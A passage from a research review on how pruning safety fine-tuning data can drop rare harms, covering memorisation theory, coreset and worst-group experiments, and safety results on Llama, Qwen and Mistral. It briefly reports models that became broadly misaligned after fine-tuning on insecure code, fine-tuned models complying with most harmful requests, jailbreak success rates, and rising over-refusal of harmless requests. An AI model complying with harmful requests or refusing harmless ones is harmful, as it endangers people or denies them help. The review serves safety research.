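Scores computed with one model can be used to choose training data for another. Choosing data with gradients from Qwen3 0.6B made Llama and Olmo models safer, including one with 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues also used models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters to choose data for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 80% of the data kept, this improved safety by 15.7 and 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection.

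But transfer between models is not guaranteed. Reddy and colleagues also tried to identify insecure code from the gradients of models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on such code. Given one random insecure example and one random secure example, the fine-tuned Mistral model scored the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time using its own harmful target responses, and 83.2% of the time using a Qwen model's. The Qwen model's success rate fell from 60.4% with its own responses to 24.7% with Mistral's, meaning that it usually scored the secure example higher.

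The safety of the scoring model can matter as much as its family. Hu and colleagues computed GradShield scores using versions of a model from different points in fine-tuning. Versions trained only on harmless summaries still filtered well, but those also trained on harmful examples soon stopped separating harmful from harmless data. Developers using GradShield should therefore calculate the scores before fine-tuning, while the model still reliably refuses harmful requests.

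## Why pruning drops rare cases, and what classifier experiments show

Selecting and filtering both leave out examples, which may include the only examples of a rare harm. When the subset is small, even random selection is quite likely to leave these out.

### The odds that a rare case survives

Suppose that 20 of the 40,000 examples in a safety set concern one rare harm, and a developer keeps 700 examples at random, about the same sizes as in the test of Cliff-as-a-Judge. Each example has a 1.75% chance of surviving, so on average 0.35 of the 20 survive. The chance that none does is

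$$\left(1-\frac{700}{40{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 0.70.$$

| Examples kept | Expected survivors out of 20 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 2,400 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.3% |

If the dataset contained 50 harms this rare, a random sample of 700 examples would miss about 35 of them. In a test with the same proportions, if the model complied with every request about the missing harms, its attack success rate would rise by less than two percentage points.

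Ranking by a score changes these odds, because similar examples tend to get similar scores and so are kept or dropped together. Keeping the 700 hardest examples keeps all 20 if they all rank in that group, but none if they all rank around 1,000th, even though they would still be harder than 97% of the dataset.

Selecting by score can even remove cases that random selection would almost never lose. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, so a random tenth contains about 50 from each class. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested a method that keeps the images whose predictions fluctuate most during training. When the method kept a tenth of the data, some classes disappeared. It tended to cut most from the classes on which a model trained on all the data did worst. Yet its average accuracy was arguably the best of all the methods for one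 of the networks in the study.

Rare cases usually look difficult to the model that scores them because it has seen few similar examples. An "easy" policy, which keeps the examples with the lowest difficulty scores, therefore tends to discard them. A "hard" policy tends to keep them, but it also keeps mislabelled examples and one-off cases. If 400 of the 40,000 examples have wrong labels and all of them rank near the top for difficulty, they make up 2% of a "hard" subset of 20,000 but 57% of one of 700.

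### Why rare examples look like mistakes

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason why even a better score sometimes cannot keep the rare cases and drop the mistakes. The paper examines why neural networks fit nearly all their training labels, including odd ones that seem useless.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in flight. The mixture is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all cases. Feldman also assumes that a model often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has been trained on at least one example from that subpopulation.

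A dataset of $n$ examples will contain exactly one example from many subpopulations. Some of these subpopulations make up roughly $1/n$ of all cases, so they will probably turn up again, and learning the single example's label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. Others are so rare that they will practically never recur, so learning their labels has practically no benefit. With only one example of each, an algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds, so it has to learn both to get the benefit of learning the more common kind.

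Feldman calls this memorisation and measures it by how much an example changes the model's prediction on itself:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

The main theorem puts a price on failing to learn these labels. In a special case, it states that

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong}),$$

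$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of those that have appeared exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to learn lowers accuracy by about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, a model that learned none of them would lose about seven percentage points of accuracy.

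The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that discards part of the data and trains on the rest. Pruning examples therefore does as much harm as failing to memorise them, as long as the model could not have worked out their labels from other examples. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

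Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each training image, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair.

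They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, and trained new models. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 related test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for almost all of the overall loss. Some of the pairs are nearly identical photographs, which exaggerates the benefit of memorisation. This mainly affects the strongest pairs, though, and over 80% of the pairs were weaker.

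The experiment also shows why scoring examples is difficult. The most strongly memorised images included both unusual but correct examples and mislabelled or unrecognisable ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that useful and useless rare examples both strongly influence the model's predictions for those same examples, so this measure can't separate them. Feldman and Zhang could identify the useful ones only by checking their effect on test images, which a developer can't do for a rare harm that is missing from the test set.

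### Why collecting more data may not help

A developer who selects examples at random can make up for a low survival rate by starting with a larger dataset and keeping the same fraction. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, show that this may not work when the developer selects examples by score.

Suppose a developer always keeps the highest-scoring fraction $r$ of the data. As the dataset grows, the score needed to survive settles at a fixed threshold $q_r$. The subset then contains only cases from the region

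$$A_r = \{z : \text{score}(z) \ge q_r\}.$$

If $\mu$ is the original distribution of cases, the subset's distribution approaches $\mu$ restricted to $A_r$ and rescaled by $1/r$. More data adds examples inside $A_r$ but none outside it, and $A_r$ shrinks as $r$ gets smaller. Random selection leaves the distribution unchanged, so with enough data it leads to the best model the training method can find.

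Pruning by score does permanent damage if the best model for the restricted distribution is not the best for the original one. Ayed and Hayou prove that this happens in two-class problems when the score depends on the labels, the model is flexible enough, and $r$ is below some threshold. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any smoothly varying score does worse than random selection on some data distribution when $r$ is small. A score that ignores labels preserves the mix of labels inside the region it keeps, but the model still learns nothing about cases outside that region.

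One of their examples shows that keeping only difficult cases can reverse the usual labels. Suppose the correct label for a type of case is 1 with probability 0.95, and difficulty is the gap between the actual label and that probability. Out of 100 such cases, about 95 have the label 1 and a difficulty of 0.05, and five have the label 0 and a difficulty of 0.95. A policy that keeps only cases with a difficulty above 0.5 keeps just those five. On the other side of the decision boundary, where the usual label is 0, it keeps only the cases labelled 1. In a simulation that kept 20% of the data, the usual label on each side was reversed in the subset, even though the difficulty scores came from the true model.

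A safety set could fail in the same way. If five in every hundred responses to some harmful request comply by mistake, a model that normally refuses will give those five the highest loss. Keeping the examples with the highest loss would then select only the harmful answers.

In image experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three common scores generally did worse than random selection when less than about 30% of the data was left. One of them, which favours images near the boundary between classes, was competitive in some settings.

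*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping only the hardest examples, those nearest the decision boundary, is optimal for a simple classifier if data is plentiful and the scoring model points in exactly the right direction. Error then falls in proportion to $\phi$ rather than $\sqrt{\phi}$, where $\phi$ is small when examples are abundant. But a scoring model that already separates the classes perfectly is difficult to obtain, particularly for harms it has rarely seen.

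### Worst-group accuracy in ten datasets

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on which groups pruning harms. The experiments used ten classification datasets, each with a clue that usually predicts the label but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the clue is the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of about 4,800 images show a waterbird on land. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, and the clue is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

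They measured the strength of the clue by the bias level, the largest value of

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

over all labels $y$ and clues $a$. In Waterbirds, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds but only about 26% of all birds, so the bias level is about 3.7. A value of 1 would mean that the clue is equally common in every class.

One of their five scores was EL2N, the length of the model's error vector:

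$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ lists the predicted probability of each class and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, an image whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.95 scores 0.07, and one whose labelled class gets 0.05 scores 1.34. A waterbird on land could score 1.34 because the background misleads the model, and so could a landbird with the wrong label.

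The other scores were the model's uncertainty, the number of times it learned and then forgot an example, and the distances from an example's embedding to a cluster centre and to a class centre. The five policies were random, easy, hard, median and stratified selection. Every subset had equal numbers from each class as far as possible. For comparison, a group-balanced policy drew equally from every combination of label and clue, using group labels that a developer usually doesn't have.

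Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination where the model does worst. The table gives it for five of the datasets after pruning by EL2N score to 40% of the data. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in CelebA, it judges whether the person in a photo has blond hair.

| Dataset | Random | Easy | Median | Stratified | Hard | Group-balanced |
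|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 50.5% | 73.1% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 58.6% | 66.5% | 63.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 71.1% |

Easy selection had lower worst-group accuracy than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was much higher but its average accuracy was five points lower. Hard selection beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three, including both text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, by more than 14 points each. Its successes were therefore all in image classification, which is a poor basis for recommending it for language data.

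The tables have no error ranges, and some of the results look noisy. For example, worst-group accuracy for random selection on CivilComments was 77.9% with 10% of the data and 72.4% with 60%. The gaps of 14 to 34 points on Waterbirds and CivilComments are more convincing than the small ones elsewhere.

The results also depended on the type of score. EL2N and uncertainty ranked many examples that contradicted the misleading clue as difficult, so the selection policy strongly affected how many were kept. On several realistic datasets, the distance scores barely distinguished these examples from the rest. In one dataset of cars, keeping a tenth of the images by EL2N gave a bias level of 1.54 for hard selection and 2.0 for easy selection, compared with 1.92 for random selection. With one of the distance scores, the bias level stayed between 1.92 and 1.93 under every policy. On CivilComments,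 easy selection by that score gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.3%, slightly above random selection.

### Smaller subsets

The next table shows what happened as the subsets shrank, again with EL2N. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 40% | 58.2% / 96.6% | 30.2% / 95.2% | 74.6% / 98.0% |
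| Waterbirds, 10% | 40.5% / 95.3% | 29.1% / 95.1% | 68.5% / 96.7% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 44.7% / 95.3% | 24.8% / 94.8% | 31.9% / 85.2% |
| CivilComments, 40% | 77.4% / 88.8% | 43.2% / 68.1% | 63.0% / 84.3% |
| CivilComments, 10% | 77.9% / 85.3% | 34.8% / 58.1% | 5.0% / 10.0% |
| CivilComments, 5% | 66.6% / 77.3% | 29.6% / 56.0% | 7.2% / 11.1% |

Most of the damage from easy selection on Waterbirds doesn't show up in average accuracy. With 5% of the images, training on the easy subset gave an average accuracy only half a point lower than training on the random subset, but a worst-group accuracy 20 points lower. The average weights each group by its share of the original data, and waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that data.

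Hard selection's advantage on Waterbirds disappeared between 10% and 5% of the data. On CivilComments it had no advantage at any of these sizes, and with a tenth of the data, average accuracy was 10.0%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the classifier had probably learned something close to the reverse of the correct labels, as in Ayed and Hayou's example. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so CivilComments probably contains many doubtful labels that hard selection would choose. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, hard selection with a tenth of the data also did worse than guessing, at 19.5%.

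Hard selection gave less biased subsets than easy selection on all ten datasets, even where the accuracy of models trained on the hard subsets collapsed. Dharmasiri and colleagues also fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds and the car dataset, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Having enough examples of a rare group is therefore not sufficient if they are the hardest ones available.

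Pruning can also help a minority group if it mostly removes the majority. *RCAP* (2026) reports a method that removed 90% of the examples in Waterbirds and CelebA and still gave higher worst-group accuracy than training on all of them. But methods that chose a fixed subset before training failed completely on the worst group in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A safety set with hundreds of distinct harms may be more like ImageNet than like Waterbirds or CelebA, which have four groups each.

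### Why hard selection falls below random

Zheng, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of these collapses in *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022). The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, for selecting images at random and for selecting the hardest images by two scores. "Forgetting" counts how often the model learned an image and later got it wrong. The last two columns give the average distance from a test image to the nearest image in the subset, measured in a trained model's internal features.

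| Share kept | Random | Hardest by forgetting | Hardest by EL2N | Distance, random | Distance, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.496 | 0.492 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| 30% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 87.5% | 0.532 | 0.551 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 62.7% | 70.3% | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| 10% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 22.3% | 0.589 | 0.631 |

Their main explanation is that hard selection loses the common cases. Easy images tend to lie in dense regions, where many similar images belong to the same class. A subset with half the data still contains plenty of them, so replacing some with harder ones helps. A subset with a tenth of the data may contain none, so the model never trains on a typical cat or lorry. Because hard selection keeps more hard images than easy ones, mislabelled images also make up a growing share of the subset.

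The distances support this explanation but can't account for the whole collapse. The hardest 20% by forgetting were slightly closer to the test images than a random 10% was (0.580 against 0.589), yet accuracy was 62.7% with the hard subset and 79.0% with the random one. The kinds of image in the subset must therefore matter too, not only their distance. Mislabelled images are an obvious possible cause, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 has few of them. Deliberately adding wrong labels would test this more directly, but *Data Pruning* (2026) notes that few pruning studies do so.

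Two variations suggest that both the missing easy images and the surplus of very hard ones lowered accuracy. With a tenth of the data, discarding hard images first instead of easy ones raised accuracy from 34.0% to 80.6%, slightly above random selection. Spreading the choice over all levels of difficulty, without discarding the hardest, raised it from 34.0% to 59.4%. On ImageNet, selecting hard images by forgetting score did as well as random selection with a tenth of the data. Zheng and colleagues suggest this happened because many images had the same score, so the method had to choose randomly among them.

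This study measured average accuracy and distance, both of which give common cases the most weight. A subset that lost a rare group could still score well on both, just as the easy subsets of Waterbirds scored well on average accuracy. "Coverage" in the paper therefore doesn't mean that a subset includes every kind of case.

The best subset also changes with the budget. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) finds that the best small subset is not simply part of the best larger one, and that the examples easiest to drop when data is plentiful are the ones a small subset needs. A developer who has ranked a safety set for a budget of 20,000 examples should not just take the first 700 from that list.

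### What may carry over to language models

The calculation of how many rare cases survive pruning applies to any dataset, including one of harmful requests and refusals. Pruning by score can also keep or drop whole groups of similar requests, and an average test result can hide the loss of a group.

Safety data plausibly contains similar misleading clues. Most requests that mention poison are paired with refusals, so the word predicts a refusal much as water predicts a waterbird. The exceptions are harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about cleaning products, and harmful requests with innocent wording. An easy policy could drop both kinds, and the model might then refuse the harmless questions and comply with the harmful requests. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments measured refusals.

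Feldman's argument carries over less well, because it assumes that a model can't handle a rare case without an example of it. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about poisoning and fraud. In *Safety at One Shot*, one refusal about security checks restored refusals on many other subjects, although those models had previously had safety training. The image models in the CIFAR experiments had far less prior knowledge. Dharmasiri and colleagues started from pretrained models, but their text model was BERT, which was trained on books and English Wikipedia and is tiny by current standards.

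Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that a network with good internal features needs to memorise less. When they trained whole networks on subsets of CIFAR-100, 18,099 images had a memorisation score above 0.25. When they retrained only the last layer, using features from a network trained on all the data, the number fell to 38. But those features had already been trained on the same images and labels, so the comparison probably overstates how well a pretrained model would handle a case it had never seen.

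However, dropping a rare example could worsen a model's performance on more than that one kind of case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of what it has learned. For safety, such a combination might be a rare harm inside an unfamiliar kind of role play.

Ayed and Hayou's theorems don't settle the matter either, because they assume a fixed-size model and an ever-growing dataset, while safety fine-tuning often adjusts billions of parameters with a few thousand examples. Ayed and Hayou explicitly exclude the case where the model and the dataset grow together.

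Hard selection has not consistently collapsed in language-model experiments. Yin and colleagues kept only the examples with the largest drops in refusal score, fewer than 2% of the total, and still removed most of the unsafe behaviour. Their score depends on the model's own reasoning rather than on the reference response, so a wrong response would not push an example up the ranking. Qi and colleagues used a ranking that did depend on the labels, and accuracy on safety comparisons fell sharply when they halved an already small subset of one preference dataset. The classifier results are probably most relevant to methods that rank examples using labels, especially when the labels are noisy.

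The classifier experiments also had known groups, most of them far larger than 20 in 40,000. The smallest group in CivilComments had 12,731 comments, so even a 5% random sample would contain hundreds. A rare harm in a safety set may have no category of its own and no test requests, in which case nobody can calculate the model's accuracy on it.

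## Evidence of lost cases in language-model safety training

To show that pruning has weakened a language model's safety, a study must find a gap in the training data, find that the model responds worse to the missing kind of request, and show that the gap is the reason. Several studies have found gaps, and a few have found worse responses to particular kinds of request. Apparently none has traced worse responses on a rare harm to the examples that pruning removed.

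### Features missing from a random subset

Li and colleagues give the clearest measurement of what pruning removes from a safety set. A language model labelled the features of their sparse autoencoder and marked 11,470 of about 129,000 as related to safety. By these labels, the 1,200 harmful requests in Less is Safer covered 91.7% of the safety features. A random subset of the same size covered 70.8%, so it missed more than three times as many.

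A model may behave safely even when its training data misses a feature, because it may already refuse the requests that would activate that feature. In this study, safety did not closely follow coverage. The random and selected subsets of 2,400 harmful requests gave almost the same average unsafe rates. Li and colleagues also rebuilt the whole dataset using the labelled features instead of their own, much longer list. With the labelled features, the average unsafe rate was 4.5% on Llama and 8.9% on Qwen, compared with 4.4% and 9.7% with the longer list.

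These averages could still hide a rare harm that the benchmarks hardly test. Li and colleagues warn that their small dataset "may leave certain extreme scenarios undercovered", but they don't identify or test any.

### Losses by type of request

Losses are easier to look for by type of attack, because some benchmarks separate plain harmful requests from jailbreaks. Li and colleagues cut three safety sets to 2,400 random examples each. The table shows unsafe rates on SALAD-Bench after training on each full set and after training on its random subset.

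| Safety set | Llama, plain | Llama, jailbreaks | Qwen, plain | Qwen, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 1.2% → 1.4% | 1.2% → 1.4% | 1.7% → 1.8% | 2.3% → 6.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, 26,000 | 1.1% → 1.7% | 2.2% → 2.5% | 1.9% → 2.2% | 3.6% → 3.9% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 5.7% → 5.9% | 14.9% → 33.1% | 5.4% → 3.4% | 12.3% → 10.7% |

In two of the six combinations, the model became much less safe on jailbreaks but hardly changed on plain requests, so testing only plain requests would have missed the problem. Llama's unsafe rate on jailbreaks more than doubled with the WildJailbreak subset, and Qwen's tripled with the TRIDENT-Edge subset.

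But missing examples may not be the cause. WildJailbreak contains so many jailbreaks that a random 2,400 examples should still include plenty. The models trained on subsets also got much less training, because every run made two passes over its data. That took 150 steps for a subset and about 16,400 for all of WildJailbreak. On another benchmark, S-Eval, the same two models got worse on plain requests and jailbreaks by roughly the same proportion.

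Cutting down WildJailbreak more consistently worsened the models' responses to harmless requests. The cut also removed most of the dataset's harmless examples. On OKTest, a set of harmless requests with sensitive wording, refusals rose from 6.6% to 23.7% for Llama and from 5.1% to 18.0% for Qwen. Averaged over five such tests, refusals rose by only about eight percentage points for Llama and five for Qwen.

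A subset can also score better overall but do worse on one type of request. On Qwen, Less is Safer had a better F1 than a random TRIDENT-Edge subset, but the model trained on it gave unsafe responses to 16.3% of S-Eval's plain harmful requests, compared with 3.9% for the random subset. This is probably because half of the Less is Safer dataset is harmless examples, which leaves room for only half as many refusals. Plain greedy selection had a similar trade-off between jailbreaks and direct requests, and Cliff-as-a-Judge fell further short of the full set on WildJailbreak than on JailbreakBench.

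Results by kind of harm are scarcer. Pham and colleagues tested their models on 700 requests labelled with 14 categories of harm, but report only an average on their 0-to-4 severity scale. If the categories are equally large, going from perfectly safe (0) to as harmful as possible (4) in one category would raise a model's average by 0.29. With 150 examples, their best method beat random selection by the same amount, scoring 1.19 against 1.48. Kumar and colleagues report scarce and common categories separately, but only for models trained on all the pairs.

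Neither Li and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues compare languages or dialects, so their results can't show whether a pruned safety set protects people less well when they write in a language or dialect that is rare in the data.

### Categories left out of training

In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when safe training examples cover only a few kinds of harm. They added four small networks, called experts, to Mistral 7B and trained each on harmful answers from one category: drugs and weapons, cybercrime, economic crime, or psychological harm. They then trained a router on 800 safe, informative responses written by GPT-4, 200 for each of the four categories. The router selects two experts at every layer for every token and determines how to combine them.

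The tests covered these four categories and 15 that were missing from training. The average share of safe responses rose from 17.7% to 87.3% in the 15 missing categories and from 16.1% to 83.5% in the four trained ones. The next table gives some of the results, including those of a router trained on only 80 safe responses.

| Category | Safe examples in training? | Original model | Router trained on 80 | Router trained on 800 |
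|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and weapons | yes | 18.1% | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| Economic crime | yes | 16.5% | 75.0% | 86.9% |
| Psychological harm | yes | 20.5% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Copyright | no | 27.1% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Human trafficking | no | 14.3% | 65.6% | 81.7% |
| National security | no | 11.5% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| Average of all 19 | | 17.4% | 81.6% | 86.5% |

The model was not unusually unsafe on the categories left out of its training. With 800 training examples, its weakest missing category was national security, but it did even worse on drugs and weapons, which it had trained on. Some missing categories are similar to trained ones, such as white-collar crime and economic crime. But the model also did well on copyright and animal abuse, which have much less in common with the training examples.

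Reducing the number of examples affected some categories far more than others. With 80 responses instead of 800, the share of safe responses was about five points lower on average, but 16 points lower for human trafficking and more than 17 points lower for drugs and weapons. This is probably the closest published result to a hidden loss from using less safety data, although the smaller set still included examples from the category with the largest drop. Some of the variation is noise, since national security did better with fewer examples. Most of the percentages for the smaller set are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test requests per category. If so, a single figure could easily be off by about eight points.

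The generalisation to missing categories may also depend on this unusual training method. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral in the ordinary way on the same 800 responses, only 16% of its answers in the four trained categories were safe. With 8,000 responses, 71% to 79% of its answers in those categories were safe, but Hashemzadeh and colleagues do not report how that model did in the other 15 categories.

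Their safety measure is also fairly easy to satisfy. A router using four random, untrained experts gave safe responses 80.5% of the time in the trained categories, although its answers scored only 1.1 out of 10 for informativeness. A safe response is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the harm. The main model's answers scored about 7.6, so they were at least relevant.

### Removing one kind of data from a repair method

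*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) provides a more dramatic example of a hidden loss, but only by analogy. The method attaches a small side network to a fine-tuned model. This network reads the model's activations, estimates whether a request is harmful, and sends harmful requests to a refusal. A separate hypernetwork generates the side network's weights, so developers need not train a new one for each fine-tuned model.

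To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 18 ordinary datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned model. The hypernetwork learned to predict the side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's activations. They then removed one kind of dataset at a time and tested the method on models fine-tuned on four other datasets.

| Datasets removed | Number left | Task accuracy | Harmful responses |
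|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 61.6% | 0.05% |
| Dialogue | 16 | 61.4% | 0.05% |
| Mathematics and code | 15 | 61.3% | 0.08% |
| Question answering | 15 | 61.0% | 0.15% |
| Instruction following | 12 | 61.4% | 4.88% |

The rate of 0.05% corresponds to one or two harmful responses among 2,800, and 4.88% to about 137. Task accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference.

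The removed datasets contained everyday instructions rather than a category of harm. Each one also gave the hypernetwork a whole fine-tuned model to learn from, which is very different from a single refusal in a safety set. The instruction-following test removed six datasets, while the others removed two or three. In a separate test, Aliev and colleagues found that the method tolerated the loss of up to four datasets but performed much worse when more were removed. The number removed may therefore explain part of the damage.

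### Filters and text by or about minorities

The evidence that selection removes particular groups' text is stronger, but it comes mainly from pretraining data. Developers filter web pages for quality or toxicity before training a language model on them. Many filters treat Wikipedia, books and news as the standard, and *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that any such filter implies a judgement about whose language is good. *AboutMe* (2024) used website authors' descriptions of themselves to study the effects of ten quality and English-language filters.

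Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. They compared two versions of C4, a large web dataset, one of which leaves out pages containing words on a block list. The block list reduced the whole dataset by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. It reduced the documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

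They also ran 16 automatic filters on text from another web dataset. Thirteen were more likely to remove text classified as African American Language than text classified as White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia.

Errors by the dialect classifier make these comparisons less certain. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample of C4 documents. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the documents to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8, the threshold in the filter test. Many of the documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a quality filter should probably remove. But the block list also lowered the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that Deas and colleagues measured, so classification error is unlikely to fully explain the unequal removal.

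More recent work has found similar problems with text about minorities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three safety classifiers on sentences from the web. A sexual word list and all three safety classifiers flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. For Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people because it contained no terms specific to transgender people.

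These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not apply to web text in general. Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by safety classifiers. But Stranisci and colleagues chose many of these sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the real rate of mistaken removal is probably lower.

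The filters also missed harms outside their usual focus on slurs, toxicity and sex. Among the sentences that no filter flagged but Llama Guard classified as unsafe, about a third concerned privacy and 6.7% concerned weapons that can kill indiscriminately.

Safety fine-tuning could have the same problem, because researchers use some of the same classifiers to select data. Yin and colleagues used Llama Guard to choose safety examples, and Hu and colleagues tested it as a filter for task data. If Llama Guard flags harmless text about transgender people too often, filtering task data with it could remove helpful answers about them. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so they could not test whether filtering would make a model's answers worse.

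### Why a missing example may not matter

There is a good argument that most of these gaps do little harm. Li and colleagues suggest that a model already learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and when to help. If so, training on a few refusals about fraud and burglary could be enough for the model to refuse a request about poisoning.

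Hashemzadeh and colleagues' results on missing categories support this, as does *Safety at One Shot*, which restored refusals with a single example. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) provides evidence from the activations of three models that write code. After harmful fine-tuning, simple classifiers could still recognise harmful requests from these activations. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the classifiers ranked them correctly more than 97% of the time.

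But the same fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests, so a model can recognise a harm and still not refuse, as *DataShield* also suggested. This fine-tuning deliberately trained the models to comply, so the result does not show that leaving out a few refusals would have a similar effect.

How a model recognizes harm may also depend partly on the kind of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found a general harm signal in three models, along with separate signals for particular categories. Strengthening a category's own signal could cause a refusal, though the effect varied between models. The general signal could explain why safety training extends to categories it didn't include. If a rare harm activates the general signal only weakly, the model might still need examples of that harm.

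One experiment could distinguish successful generalisation from an undetected loss. A developer would take a model with no safety training and fine-tune one copy on a full safety set. The other copy would be trained on the same set, but with every example of one rare harm replaced by examples of common harms, keeping the number of examples and training steps equal. Both copies would answer several hundred requests about the missing harm, some plain and some disguised. If safety generalises, the two should refuse about equally often. If the missing examples mattered, the second copy would comply with more of these requests, even if its average attack success rate hardly changed.

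There appears to be no published study of this kind, nor any controlled study that prunes a safety set by different amounts and measures rare harms separately. Hashemzadeh and colleagues came close by testing 15 missing categories, but they did not train the same four-expert model on safe responses from those categories, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe responses that training would have prevented.

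## Keeping rare cases in a small subset and testing for their loss

Nobody knows how much a missing category of harm matters, but keeping a few examples of it uses little of the subset. Most methods for keeping rare cases reserve places for different parts of the dataset instead of filling the whole subset from one ranking. The parts can be levels of difficulty, groups of similar examples or categories of harm.

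### Drawing from every level of difficulty

Zheng and colleagues, who investigated why selecting only the hardest images fails, also proposed a remedy. Their method first discards a chosen share of the hardest examples, because many of them may have wrong labels. It divides the range of the remaining scores into 50 intervals of equal width, then shares out the budget:

1. Take the interval with the fewest examples.
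2. Divide the remaining budget by the number of intervals left, and draw that many examples at random from the interval, or all of them if it has fewer.
3. Subtract the number drawn from the budget and repeat with the next smallest interval.

Suppose there are four intervals with 10, 100, 400 and 490 examples, and the budget is 200. An equal share would be 50 per interval, but the smallest has only 10, so the method takes all 10 and splits the remaining 190 among the others as 63, 63 and 64. A random sample of 200 would contain about 2, 20, 80 and 98 examples from the four intervals.

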